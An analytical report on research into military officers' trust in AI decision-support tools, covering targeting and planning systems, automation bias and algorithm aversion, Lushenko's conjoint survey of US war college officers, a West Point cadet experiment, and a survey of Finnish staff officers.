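# Surveys and Experiments on Military Officers' Trust in AI Decision Support

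## What does it mean to say that an officer trusts an AI system?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers a person a classification, an option or a recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces already use such systems to find and rank targets, and are testing them for drafting plans. Researchers have begun to use questionnaires, survey experiments and wargames to study how officers weigh this advice against their own judgment.

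The surveys and experiments have three competing interpretations. The first is that officers refuse on principle to let a machine make certain decisions. The second is that they defer to the machine too readily. The third is that their trust depends on rank, service branch, task and the system's record. It is hard to choose between them because "trust" covers several things, and the same officer can show one without the others.

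### What the software does for a commander

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, commanders and their staffs are interested in AI mainly because they must combine a great deal of information quickly. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) list six functions of a decision-support system. It takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its picture with other users and connects directly to older military systems.

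Target identification is the most developed use. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command (such as a headquarters that runs operations across a region) uses it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that, with Maven, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

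Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, illustrate how an officer might use such a system. An analyst asks the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. The analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on the scene. The revised option involves a larger blast, and the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. An officer in this process receives advice from the system several times, and could reasonably accept its identification of the target while doubting its estimate of civilian harm.

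Planning usually produces a course of action, which is a sequence of moves with the forces and timings to carry it out. In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools for this with Canadian and British operators in the DASH 3 experiment. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools drafted courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best tools were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. This comparison probably overstates the machines' advantage, because it sets the best machines against typical human performance and comes from an Air Force public affairs office. In the earlier DASH 2, the software was only about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The article also mentions a case in which 70% of the recommendations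 were valid and one change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in one trial in the series, for which developers had only two weeks to build their tools, people had to check the machine's plans because some did not work.

How much an officer should rely on a planning tool depends heavily on whether its record is closer to 97% or 70%. Plans are also harder to check than identifications. Someone can usually find out afterwards whether an aircraft was hostile, but a plan's merit depends on what the enemy does, which CSET counts among the uncertainties no system can remove. In these trials, "viable" is a judgment about a plan that nobody has carried out in combat.

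### How it differs from an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The policy covers only weapon systems, so, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it does not apply to decision-support software, even software that proposes whom to strike.

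The same hardware can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on whether to attack. The policy may change, as the White House ordered the Pentagon in mid-2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

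For the study of trust, the important difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon is that decision support lets a person refuse. That safeguard depends on the person's judgment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has already shaped the choice before the officer sees it. If the officer then approves every recommendation, the system differs little from an autonomous weapon except that a person signs off.

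### Which officers the researchers study

Researchers tend to recruit participants in classrooms at military schools, which serve people at successive stages of an officer's career. Cadets are students at a military academy such as West Point, usually in their early twenties, who will become junior officers. After about a decade of service, officers at around the rank of major may attend a staff college, where they learn to plan for large formations. War colleges teach more experienced officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels or their naval equivalents, and future generals and admirals come from this group.

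Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55, and thought that their seniority and their services' conservative habits might incline them to distrust AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran an experiment with West Point cadets, whom they describe as AI natives with some formal schooling in the technology. Age, rank, combat experience and familiarity with AI all change together over a career, so a difference between cadets and colonels has several possible causes. The captains and majors who do much of the daily work on an operational staff rank between these two samples. Kahn and colleagues recommend that researchers next test mid-career and late-career officers and non-commissioned officers, among other groups.

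### Four things that go by the name of trust

An officer who approves of a technology thinks the armed forces should have it. An officer who says he or she trusts a system is stating a belief that it will perform reliably as expected, which researchers usually measure on a rating scale. Reliance is following the system's advice, which an observer can record regardless of what the officer says. A commander wants a subordinate with a fallible tool to follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

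None of these guarantees the next. A colonel who favours AI in targeting may still distrust the particular system he has been given. A captain may distrust the tool but follow it anyway, because time has run out or because the unit's procedures require it. Kahn and colleagues warn that if procedures require staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, and the individual officer may have no bias. Social pressure can have a similar effect. Lushenko notes that leaders set the culture of a unit, so officers may express trust in AI partly because of how it looks to others.

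The published measures do not fully separate some of these concepts. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform reliably. That definition includes both a belief and an act, but the officers in the study only gave ratings. The seven-statement "trust battery" in the cadet study includes whether AI is exciting and whether it is sinister, which are closer to approval. Another item, on whether AI is more accurate than people, is closer to trust. Kahn and colleagues measured behaviour separately, so readers can compare what respondents said with what they did.

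### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated trust

Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an officer to act on bad advice (an error of commission), for example by striking a truck that the software wrongly labelled a missile launcher. It can also lead an officer to miss a real launcher because the software raised no alert (an error of omission). Errors of omission are harder to study because the researcher has to detect a failure to act.

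Algorithm aversion, by contrast, means rejecting a machine's advice when its accuracy warrants following it, or preferring a human source of equal quality. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. The case shows that ignoring a machine can also kill people. It is less clearly an example of aversion, because a crew under that much stress may misread or overlook a system without distrusting it.

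Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is. An officer with calibrated trust may rely heavily on one tool and hardly at all on another, or rely on the same tool in clear weather but not in fog. Lushenko lists "calibrated trust" among the names other scholars use for trust based on expected performance. Trust based on expected performance is a weaker idea, because an officer's expectations can be wrong.

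Principled resistance means refusing to let a machine make a decision, however accurate it is. It can look like algorithm aversion, but the two call for different responses. An averse officer misjudges the system's performance, and reviewing its record might correct the mistake. A principled objector may already know the record and still believe that a human should make the decision.

### Three ways of measuring it

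The simplest design is the attitude survey, in which respondents say how far they agree with statements about AI or whether they would support some use of it. Surveys suit questions of principle, since an officer can state outright that no machine should decide to kill. They work poorly for the field's other questions. Respondents may picture different systems when they read "AI", and if a question describes a tool as accurate, supervised and harmless to civilians, researchers cannot tell which of those qualities led respondents to approve of it.

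A conjoint experiment deals with that last problem. Respondents rate a series of profiles whose features vary at random. In the war college experiment each profile described a military AI capability by nine features, including its precision, its degree of autonomy and the civilian casualties that resulted, and officers rated their trust from one to five. Because a computer draws the features at random, profiles with full autonomy and profiles with human control resemble each other, on average, in every other respect. The researcher can therefore subtract one group's mean rating from the other's:

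effect of human control = mean rating with human control − mean rating with full autonomy

If the means were 0.65 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect would be 0.10. Political scientists call this quantity the average marginal component effect. Because it is an average across all the other features, it can hide the fact that a feature matters greatly in some profiles and not at all in others. Random draws also produce odd combinations, and Lushenko concedes that one is a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. More fundamentally, officers in such an experiment rate a description of a system and never receive advice from it, so the design measures stated trust and not reliance.

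Researchers observe reliance by giving people a task, showing them advice after they answer, and letting them revise. In the cadet experiment, respondents had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. In the remaining rounds, which served as a control, they received no advice and their first answer was final. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. The human analyst is essential to the design because someone who ignores both advisers equally often is stubborn or confident, and has shown no particular aversion to machines.

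When AI advice contradicted a respondent's first answer, Kahn and colleagues classified the response as automation bias (following wrong advice), algorithm aversion (rejecting right advice), correct use (following right advice) or correct rejection (rejecting wrong advice). They limited this analysis to easier rounds, in which respondents could check the answer against a visual guide. They acknowledge three gaps in the design. It cannot detect errors of omission, because respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It also cannot distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. Finally, half of the advice conditions were wrong by design, a far worse record than a commander would accept from a tool in service.

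### Why a switching rate proves so little

The switching rate, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the machine's answer, reveals little as a summary of such a task. For example, suppose an officer is right 70% of the time and an AI system is right 85% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent.

They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The officer is wrong and the machine right in 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5% of cases. The officer is right and the machine wrong in 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%. So they disagree in 36% of cases, and the machine is right in 25.5 of those 36 points. The officer's final accuracy is then simple to work out:

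final accuracy = 70 + switches to a right answer − switches to a wrong answer

with each kind of switch counted per 100 cases.

| How the officer treats disagreements | Share switched | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 70% |
| Switches in half, choosing as badly as possible | 50% | 67% |
| Switches in half, at random | 50% | 77.5% |
| Switches in half, choosing as well as possible | 50% | 88% |
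| Always switches | 100% | 85% |
| Switches only when the machine is right | 71% | 95.5% |

Three officers in this table have the same switching rate of 50%, but one does worse than they would have without the machine's advice, and another does better than the machine. A switching rate alone therefore can't show whether an officer is biased or has good judgment. A researcher also has to know which advice was right, and whether the officer followed right advice more often than wrong advice.

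Even a count of how often officers follow wrong advice needs careful interpretation. The officer who always switches to the machine's answer adopts a wrong answer in 10.5 cases out of every 100, and each of these would count as automation bias under the four-way scheme. Yet this officer is 15 points more accurate than when working alone. If nothing in the picture helps the officer tell good advice from bad, always switching is the best rule, since the machine is right in 71% of the disagreements. Following wrong advice is evidence of over-reliance only if the officer could have known better, so it matters that Kahn and colleagues set aside the rounds that nobody could check.

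The assumption that the officer's and the machine's errors are independent also matters, because both may look at the same blurred image and make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the machine errs only when the officer does. They then disagree in 15% of cases, and the machine is right in all of them, so the pair cannot exceed 85% accuracy however well the officer chooses when to accept the machine's answer. With independent errors, both are wrong in only 4.5% of cases. Shared errors are hard to notice because the officer and the machine agree, and an officer who sees the machine confirm a first impression has less reason to look again.

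### What each reading predicts

The three readings predict different results when a researcher varies the system's accuracy, the stakes of the decision and the degree of human control.

| | Higher accuracy | Higher stakes | More human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled resistance | Little or no effect on the decisions officers reserve for people | Refusal once the decision reaches a moral threshold, such as killing | A large effect, whatever the accuracy |
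| Automation bias | Reliance stays high even when accuracy is poor | Little added checking | Little effect on behaviour, because officers approve what they see |
| Conditional trust | Trust and reliance rise | Officers demand more accuracy or more checking | Helpful, and most helpful when the system is error-prone |

Some results fit more than one row. If officers trust a system less when it selects targets than when it gathers intelligence, they may object on principle, or they may merely think a mistaken strike is worse than a mistaken report. A preference for human control could likewise reflect a conviction that people must decide, or a sensible precaution against a machine that sometimes fails.

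If human control is a precaution, officers should value it less as the system becomes more accurate, and should eventually accept a very accurate system with less supervision. If it is a principle, they should insist on it just as firmly at 99% accuracy as at 80%. A conjoint experiment can test this, but only if the researcher estimates the effect of control separately at each level of accuracy instead of relying on the usual average effect.

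Automation bias needs a different test, because people do not report on a questionnaire that they check advice too little. The test requires a task with known answers, in which some of the advice is wrong and respondents could find that out. Respondents with automation bias would follow wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. Respondents whose trust is conditional would follow right advice much more often than wrong advice, and the difference would be larger if they had good information about how well the system performs.

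## What makes war college officers trust an AI system?

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran the conjoint experiment on senior officers in October 2023 and published the full results in January 2026. The officers' trust rose with a system's precision, fell when the system worked without human control, and fell furthest when it harmed many civilians. This pattern fits officers who trust AI under certain conditions better than officers who reject it on principle. Lushenko's claim that the results apply to strategic decisions is much less clear.

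### The experiment

The officers were students at the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. In *Trust but verify*, an early account for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko (2024) reported nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings. Each officer rated nine profiles, so at least 89 took part. Lushenko used a convenience sample, surveying officers who were within reach rather than choosing them at random. The results cannot be generalized to the US military, or even to the Army and Navy, and Lushenko does not claim that they can.

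Every officer first read about a large war in which the US Army starts using a new AI technology against an enemy of comparable strength. A profile then described the technology by nine features, which a computer drew at random:

- **Platform:** ground, air or space.
- **Purpose:** strikes, or a job that Lushenko classes as non-lethal, such as collecting intelligence, relaying communications or protecting forces.
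- **Precision:** moderate, substantial or maximum.
- **Autonomy:** manual operation, control shared between person and machine (which Lushenko calls "mixed-initiative"), or full autonomy.
- **Civilian casualties:** from 0–2 up to a top level that one officer's comment puts at 1,000 to 2,000.
- **Soldiers saved:** from 0–2 upwards, in similar bands.
- **Contribution to the mission:** low, medium or high.
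- **Regulation:** none, American or international.
- **Another country that uses the technology:** China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia.

The officer then rated his or her trust from one ("strong distrust") to five ("strong trust"), and went on to the next profile.

Lushenko preregistered the study and checked whether the officers answered consistently. They saw one scenario twice, before and after the nine main profiles, and their two answers agreed 87% of the time, more often than random clicking would produce. However, Lushenko treated a completion time between one and ten minutes as a sign of attention, and even an officer who took all ten had only about a minute to weigh each profile's nine features and choose a rating.

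### What the estimates mean

Lushenko converted the five possible answers to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), with a midpoint of 0.5 and steps of 0.25.

Officers rated their trust, so each effect is a change in the mean trust score. Lushenko describes the effects as changes in the probability that officers trust AI, which would be right if the officers had answered yes or no. A fall of 0.09 could mean that 36% of officers lowered their rating by one step, or that 9% went from strong trust to strong distrust. The fall alone therefore does not show that the share of officers who trust the system dropped by nine percentage points.

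The table gives the main estimates. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one estimated if the feature had no effect.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in mean trust (0–1) | In steps on the five-point scale | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.44 | below .001 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 | below .01 |
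| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 | below .05 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 | +0.20 | below .05 |
| Protection | Strikes | +0.05 | +0.20 | below .10 |
| Full autonomy | Shared control | −0.09 | −0.36 | below .001 |
| Highest civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 | −1.24 | below .001 |

Some of these results are more reliable than others. Nine features with three or more levels each produce about two dozen comparisons, and Lushenko uses a p-value of .10 as the threshold for a finding. At that threshold, two or three comparisons would pass by chance even if no feature mattered. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the results on civilian casualties, precision and autonomy, but it could explain one or two of the smaller ones. The figures for protection and mission contribution deserve the least weight. The main estimates for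 precision and autonomy did not change when Lushenko added controls for the officers' political and other views.

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect. Maximum precision (0.11), international regulation (0.09), an intelligence role (0.07) and a high contribution to the mission (0.05) add up to 0.32, only just enough to cancel it. But the size of an effect in a conjoint experiment depends on how far apart the researcher sets the levels. Civilian casualties ranged from almost none to a thousand or more, whereas the lowest level of precision was moderate. If some profiles had described a system that missed half its targets, precision might have mattered as much as casualties did. The results therefore don't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about accuracy.

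### Mild trust on average

Effects measure changes in trust, so they don't show whether officers trusted these systems to begin with. Lushenko calculated marginal means to measure this. A marginal mean is the average score of all profiles that share a feature, whatever their other features.

| Profiles with this feature | Mean trust (0–1) | 95% confidence interval | On the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
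| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 | 3.80 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 | 3.48 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 | 0.56–0.63 | 3.36 |
| Shared human-machine control | 0.68 | 0.65–0.71 | 3.72 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 | 0.56–0.62 | 3.36 |
| Intelligence collection | 0.68 | 0.64–0.72 | 3.72 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 | 0.64–0.70 | 3.68 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 0.64–0.70 | 3.68 |
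| US regulation | 0.66 | 0.63–0.69 | 3.64 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 | 0.54–0.61 | 3.32 |
| Highest civilian casualties | 0.47 | 0.43–0.50 | 2.88 |

Every figure but the last is above the midpoint. Subtracting the intelligence effect from the intelligence mean gives about 0.61 even for strike systems. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko concluded that service members "question the merits" of working alongside such machines, which seems too negative given these ratings. The typical officer mildly trusted the typical system and was close to neutral about a system that caused mass civilian casualties. These levels depend on the mix of profiles, since a survey with deadlier systems would have produced lower scores throughout.

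Trust rose unevenly with precision. Going from moderate to substantial precision added only 0.03, with overlapping confidence intervals, while going from substantial to maximum added 0.08. Officers seem to have distinguished very accurate systems from all the others. On this evidence, a developer who improved a mediocre targeting tool to a decent one might gain little extra trust.

### Whether precision can make up for autonomy

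Suppose a system has moderate precision and a person shares control of it. Its developers make it fully autonomous and also raise its precision to the maximum. If the two effects simply add, then

change in mean trust = −0.09 + 0.11 = +0.02

With about a hundred officers, a difference of 0.02 is indistinguishable from zero, so on average the gain in precision roughly offsets the loss of human control. The group as a whole does not appear to refuse autonomous systems outright. If most of these officers had rejected such systems regardless of accuracy, the autonomous profiles would have scored near the bottom of the scale, but they scored 0.59.

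Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control, by a statistically significant margin. They apparently wanted the machine to contribute something, with a person able to overrule it, because officers concerned only with keeping a person in charge would have had no reason to rate the manual version lower.

An average could still hide a minority of officers who reject full autonomy outright. If some officers gave every fully autonomous system the lowest possible rating and the rest were indifferent to autonomy, the objectors would have to make up 13% of the sample (0.09 ÷ 0.68) to lower the mean from 0.68 to 0.59. The published averages therefore fit both absolute objection by about one officer in eight and slight unease among all of them. Each officer saw about three fully autonomous profiles, so the individual ratings might help to separate these possibilities,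 because an objector would give the lowest rating regardless of the system's precision.

Testing whether officers resist autonomy on principle or as a precaution would require comparing how much autonomy lowers trust at moderate precision and at maximum precision. Lushenko discusses combinations of autonomy with purpose, and of contribution to the mission with casualties and with regulation, but none of autonomy with precision. Adding the two effects, as above, is valid only if they are independent, which someone who thinks the resistance is principled would dispute.

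Lushenko also invited the officers to explain their ratings, and some of the comments sound like refusal. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI is a big part of the future and that the distrust had to be balanced against this. An officer with this view could still give a system four out of five. Another officer held that AI should not make the final "GO/NOGO decision", which is a much clearer statement of principle because it concerns who decides, regardless of accuracy. A third wanted precision above 95% from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. This officer had noticed the moral problem but was still willing to specify an acceptable level of precision. These comments show that attitudes in the sample varied, but not how common each one was.

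### Autonomous strikes

To test whether officers object to autonomy only when the machine kills, Lushenko estimated the effect of full autonomy combined with strikes and reported a coefficient of −0.12 (p < .01).

The −0.12 figure can be read in two ways. Lushenko's baselines were strikes and shared control. In an ordinary regression with those baselines, −0.12 would be the whole effect of making a strike system fully autonomous. That is only slightly worse than the average effect of −0.09, and maximum precision would almost offset it. Alternatively, −0.12 may be a further reduction on top of autonomy's effect in other roles. If strikes were one of four equally common purposes, the effect of autonomy would then be about −0.06 in the other roles and −0.18 in a strike system, and maximum precision would still leave a net effect of −0.07 for the autonomous strike system.

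The first reading fits the neighbouring numbers better. Lushenko reports gains of 0.10 to 0.11 for systems under shared control that collect intelligence, relay communications or protect forces, which is how the same regression would show that officers trust systems more in those jobs than in strikes. If this reading is right, there is only weak evidence that officers object specifically to autonomous killing. The second reading implies a substantial objection, which would fit the statement in *Trust but verify* that trust drops sharply when machines strike on their own. On both readings, autonomy lowers trust in a strike system by less than one point on the five-point scale.

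### Trust or approval

Lushenko defines trust by expected performance and distinguishes it from a judgment that something is legitimate or right. The officers may not have made this distinction. Under Lushenko's definition, a weapon that reliably does what its operator expects should score well for trust, even if it kills a thousand civilians in doing so. But the officers marked such systems down more than any others. Some may have taken the casualties as a sign that the system was unreliable, while others were probably saying that they would not want it used.

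The comments support the second explanation for at least some officers. One officer distrusted any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. This is a view about what harm is acceptable in war, so a confident forecast that the system would work as designed would not change it.

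Lushenko also draws a moral conclusion from these answers, arguing that officers expect some losses among their own troops and do not put soldiers' safety above civilians'. The ratings partly support this. Officers reacted more to civilian casualties than to soldiers saved, and they discounted systems that caused more than about 20 civilian deaths, regardless of how much the systems contributed to the mission. But the profiles stated how many soldiers a system saved, not how many died, so the ratings provide little evidence about the losses officers would tolerate.

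Another problem is that the profiles showed officers how many civilians the system had harmed, how many soldiers it had saved and how much it had helped the mission. An officer who receives a recommendation in wartime has to decide whether to rely on the system before knowing any of this. The experiment measures how officers judge a system whose results they know, but a commander may trust a tool for months before it produces such results.

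Lushenko considers the findings a challenge to earlier researchers who held that service members defer to machines uncritically. The findings do show that senior officers distinguish among systems when they read descriptions of them. It is unclear whether the same officers would check a recommendation during a crisis, since the survey, as Lushenko acknowledges, does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep.

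### Regulation, rivals and platforms

International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, a finding Lushenko emphasizes. But the mean trust scores were 0.67 for international regulation and 0.66 for American regulation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some officers clearly preferred international rules, and one explained that these would secure compliance with international law. Overall, the ratings show only that officers preferred some regulation to none.

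It is less obvious why regulation should affect trust. An officer might reason that a regulated system has probably passed more tests. Lushenko suggests another motive: outside approval may help shield commanders from blame. Lushenko also reports that congressional approval increases trust by 0.14, but the computer did not assign this feature. Officers who endorsed congressional approval gave higher ratings, and they may have differed from their colleagues in many other ways. The p-value barely met Lushenko's threshold.

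Two of the nine features had no detectable effect. Platform made no meaningful difference, and one officer called the domain "unimportant". Lushenko had expected officers to trust ground systems most, on the theory that decision-makers give more weight to vivid information and that ground combat is the most vivid form of combat.

Lushenko also expected officers to trust a technology more when adversaries were using it. Nearly all of them identified China and Russia as adversaries, but their ratings did not change with whether the other user was China, France or Saudi Arabia. One officer reasoned that if China had adopted a technology, it might also have developed ways to defeat it, which is a reason to trust it less. If other officers took China's adoption as a recommendation, the two reactions could have cancelled out. The sample was also too small to rule out minor effects, since it could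 barely detect differences of 0.05.

### Whether the experiment concerns strategic decisions

Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making" and even about attitudes during crisis escalation. The article appeared in a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. Strategic decisions in this sense include whether to start a war, how far to escalate it and on what terms to end it.

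None of these decisions appears in the scenario. The war has already begun, the Army has already adopted the technology, and no president or general asks for advice. Several of the features make sense only for equipment in the field, because a system that recommends whether to escalate has no ground, air or space platform and does not relay communications. Precision is also hard to apply to such a system. Testers can measure how often a targeting system misidentifies targets, but nobody can calculate a similar rate for a recommendation to blockade a port, because the outcome depends on how the enemy responds and the war happens only once.

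Lushenko's earlier description of the survey is closer to the scenario. In the January 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko presented it as a study of whether service members would work with AI-enhanced technologies "on the battlefield", and recommended further research on the echelon at which forces use them. By June 2025, in the abstract of a conference talk, Lushenko described the same October 2023 survey as evidence about strategic-level deliberations.

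Lushenko anticipates the objection and offers three replies. The first is that ground forces decide the outcome of a large war, so technology the Army uses has strategic consequences. But this is true of much Army equipment, including trucks, and officers' opinions of equipment don't show what they think of strategic advice.

Senior officers are responsible for combining tactical operations into campaigns that serve strategic aims, so they may apply the same considerations at every level. A colonel who worries about civilian deaths and human control in a strike system would presumably worry about them in a war plan too. But the weight officers give each consideration could differ a good deal between levels. For example, an officer might accept full autonomy in a missile defence system, where there is no time to think, but reject it in planning, where there is time to deliberate.

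In a third reply, Lushenko cites a British study of human augmentation in defence and reads it as showing that senior officers there draw on similar factors at all three levels of war. Even if they do, this would not show that the American ratings for the battlefield also apply in the war room.

Lushenko's article also cites evidence against its own argument, in research finding that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. If they do, a survey about one is a poor guide to the other. Lushenko suggests that scholars who doubt the argument could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war, which would settle the question. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the estimates as evidence about trust in battlefield technology among people who may later make strategic decisions.

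### Command level and the gap between support and trust

A separate experiment at the same two colleges, also from October 2023, did vary the level of command. Lushenko (2023) described it in *AI and the future of warfare*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Each officer read one of five scenarios. Four combined a level of decision-making (tactical or strategic) with a type of oversight (human or machine), and the fifth was a baseline that mentioned neither. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it, each from one to five.

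| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | "Centaur" warfare: people direct machines in combat | "Minotaur" warfare: machines direct people in combat |
| **Strategic decisions** | "Mosaic" warfare: AI helps people to make strategy | "Singleton" warfare: AI makes strategy |

Officers trusted singleton warfare least. Their trust was 18.8% lower than in the baseline group, compared with 10.5% lower for mosaic warfare, so human oversight recovered somewhat less than half of the loss. Both strategic scenarios reduced trust compared with a scenario that left the level open, which counts against the argument that attitudes carry over from one level to another. An officer may well view AI more favourably on the battlefield than in the war room.

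These comparisons rest on less data than the conjoint results because each officer read a single scenario and gave one trust rating instead of nine. If this sample was about as large as the other, each group had only around 20 officers, so a few unusual ratings could have noticeably changed a group's average. In one of Lushenko's two analyses, only the fall in trust for singleton warfare was statistically significant.

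The best-known result concerns minotaur warfare, in which a machine might direct a patrol of soldiers. Officers supported it more than any other kind of warfare, about 6.5% above the baseline group, but their trust in it did not rise as much, and the difference between support and trust was statistically significant. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and infers that officers may feel obliged to support forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, Lushenko made the stronger claim that senior officers have learned from military culture to support capabilities they do not trust, because their leaders keep telling them that AI will change war and that the United States must have it to stay ahead.

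That may be right, but the gap has less troubling explanations. An officer can reasonably want the Army to acquire a system that is still unreliable, because units have to use it before anyone can find and fix its faults. An officer can also expect a machine to make mistakes, but fewer than an exhausted lieutenant would. Support and trust are also separate questions, and a four on one scale may not express as much enthusiasm as a four on the other. The gap is more informative when it differs between scenarios, as it did here, because a difference in wording should affect all of them about equally.

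Other answers in the survey do not fully fit the pressure explanation. Officers who believed that the United States must adopt AI because other countries are doing so expressed more trust in it. If fear of falling behind led officers to back systems they privately doubted, one would expect those officers to show high support for AI but no more trust in it than other officers. Perhaps people who think they have no choice about a technology persuade themselves that it works. It is equally possible that officers who already trusted AI were quicker to believe that rivals would gain from it. The survey measured both beliefs at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

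## Do officers outside the United States hold similar views?

A few small studies suggest that officers outside the United States hold broadly similar views. Finnish staff officers want their forces to use AI for demanding work, but want a person to be accountable for any use of lethal force. Dutch defence personnel trusted an armed drone more when a person operated it. Both findings resemble the American war college officers' preference for machines that share control with people. However, the studies' questions differ too much to show whether officers in one country trust AI more than officers in another.

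### Finnish staff officers

The best recent evidence comes from *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen, 2026), a survey of students in Finland's General Staff Officer Course. Between 2023 and 2025, 134 students responded, 69% of those invited. They came from every branch of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard, and had served for about ten to fifteen years, which places them between the West Point cadets and the American war college students in experience.

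The officers rated six statements from 1 ("fully disagree") to 5 ("fully agree") and could explain each answer in their own words. Three of the statements were about AI:

- Advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited operations, including giving orders to soldiers.
- Armed forces should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring.
- The officer could rely directly on a common operational picture (a shared display of the forces and events in an area) that an AI system had generated.

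Turunen and Keinonen report that officers strongly support using AI in demanding tasks, provided that people stay involved in decisions.

On the first statement, many officers wrote that AI should not make decisions for people, especially decisions about lives, lethal force or legal liability. Several argued on ethical and criminal-law grounds that a human should always be responsible for lethal force. This is close to principled resistance, since greater accuracy would not make a machine answerable in court. Other officers objected on practical grounds, because they thought current AI was too immature or found "limited operations" too vague. A few comments were more accepting of AI giving orders. One suggested that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Another suggested that software could issue an order just as well as a person when a situation leaves practically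 no alternative.

In response to the second statement, several officers said that confining AI to routine work would deliberately weaken their own forces. They wanted limits set case by case, according to a system's reliability, security and usability. Those who favoured the restriction cited the current state of AI and people's capacity for original thought.

Officers' comments on the operational picture come closest to conditional trust. Many would rely on an AI-generated picture only if the system had passed enough tests, proved itself in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some expected it to be better than one drawn up by people, because AI can combine more data and may make fewer mistakes than one person, but they still wanted someone to interpret it. Many said they did not fully trust such a system yet but might in future. The Finnish officers reserved some decisions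 for people and wanted evidence before trusting AI with others, which suggests that principled resistance and conditional trust can coexist in one group, and perhaps in one officer.

These comments are less precise than the American ratings. About 68% of respondents, or roughly 90 people, wrote comments, and Turunen and Keinonen grouped them into themes without saying how many officers expressed each view. The first statement also combines two claims. An officer might accept AI that runs a resupply operation but reject AI that gives orders to soldiers, and could not express both opinions with a single rating. Turunen and Keinonen found no sign in the comments that anyone had misunderstood a question, but two officers could understand this one and still answer different halves of it. Keinonen is also a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Finnish National Defence University, and the students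 answered through an online learning platform, so some may have given the answers they thought an instructor would like.

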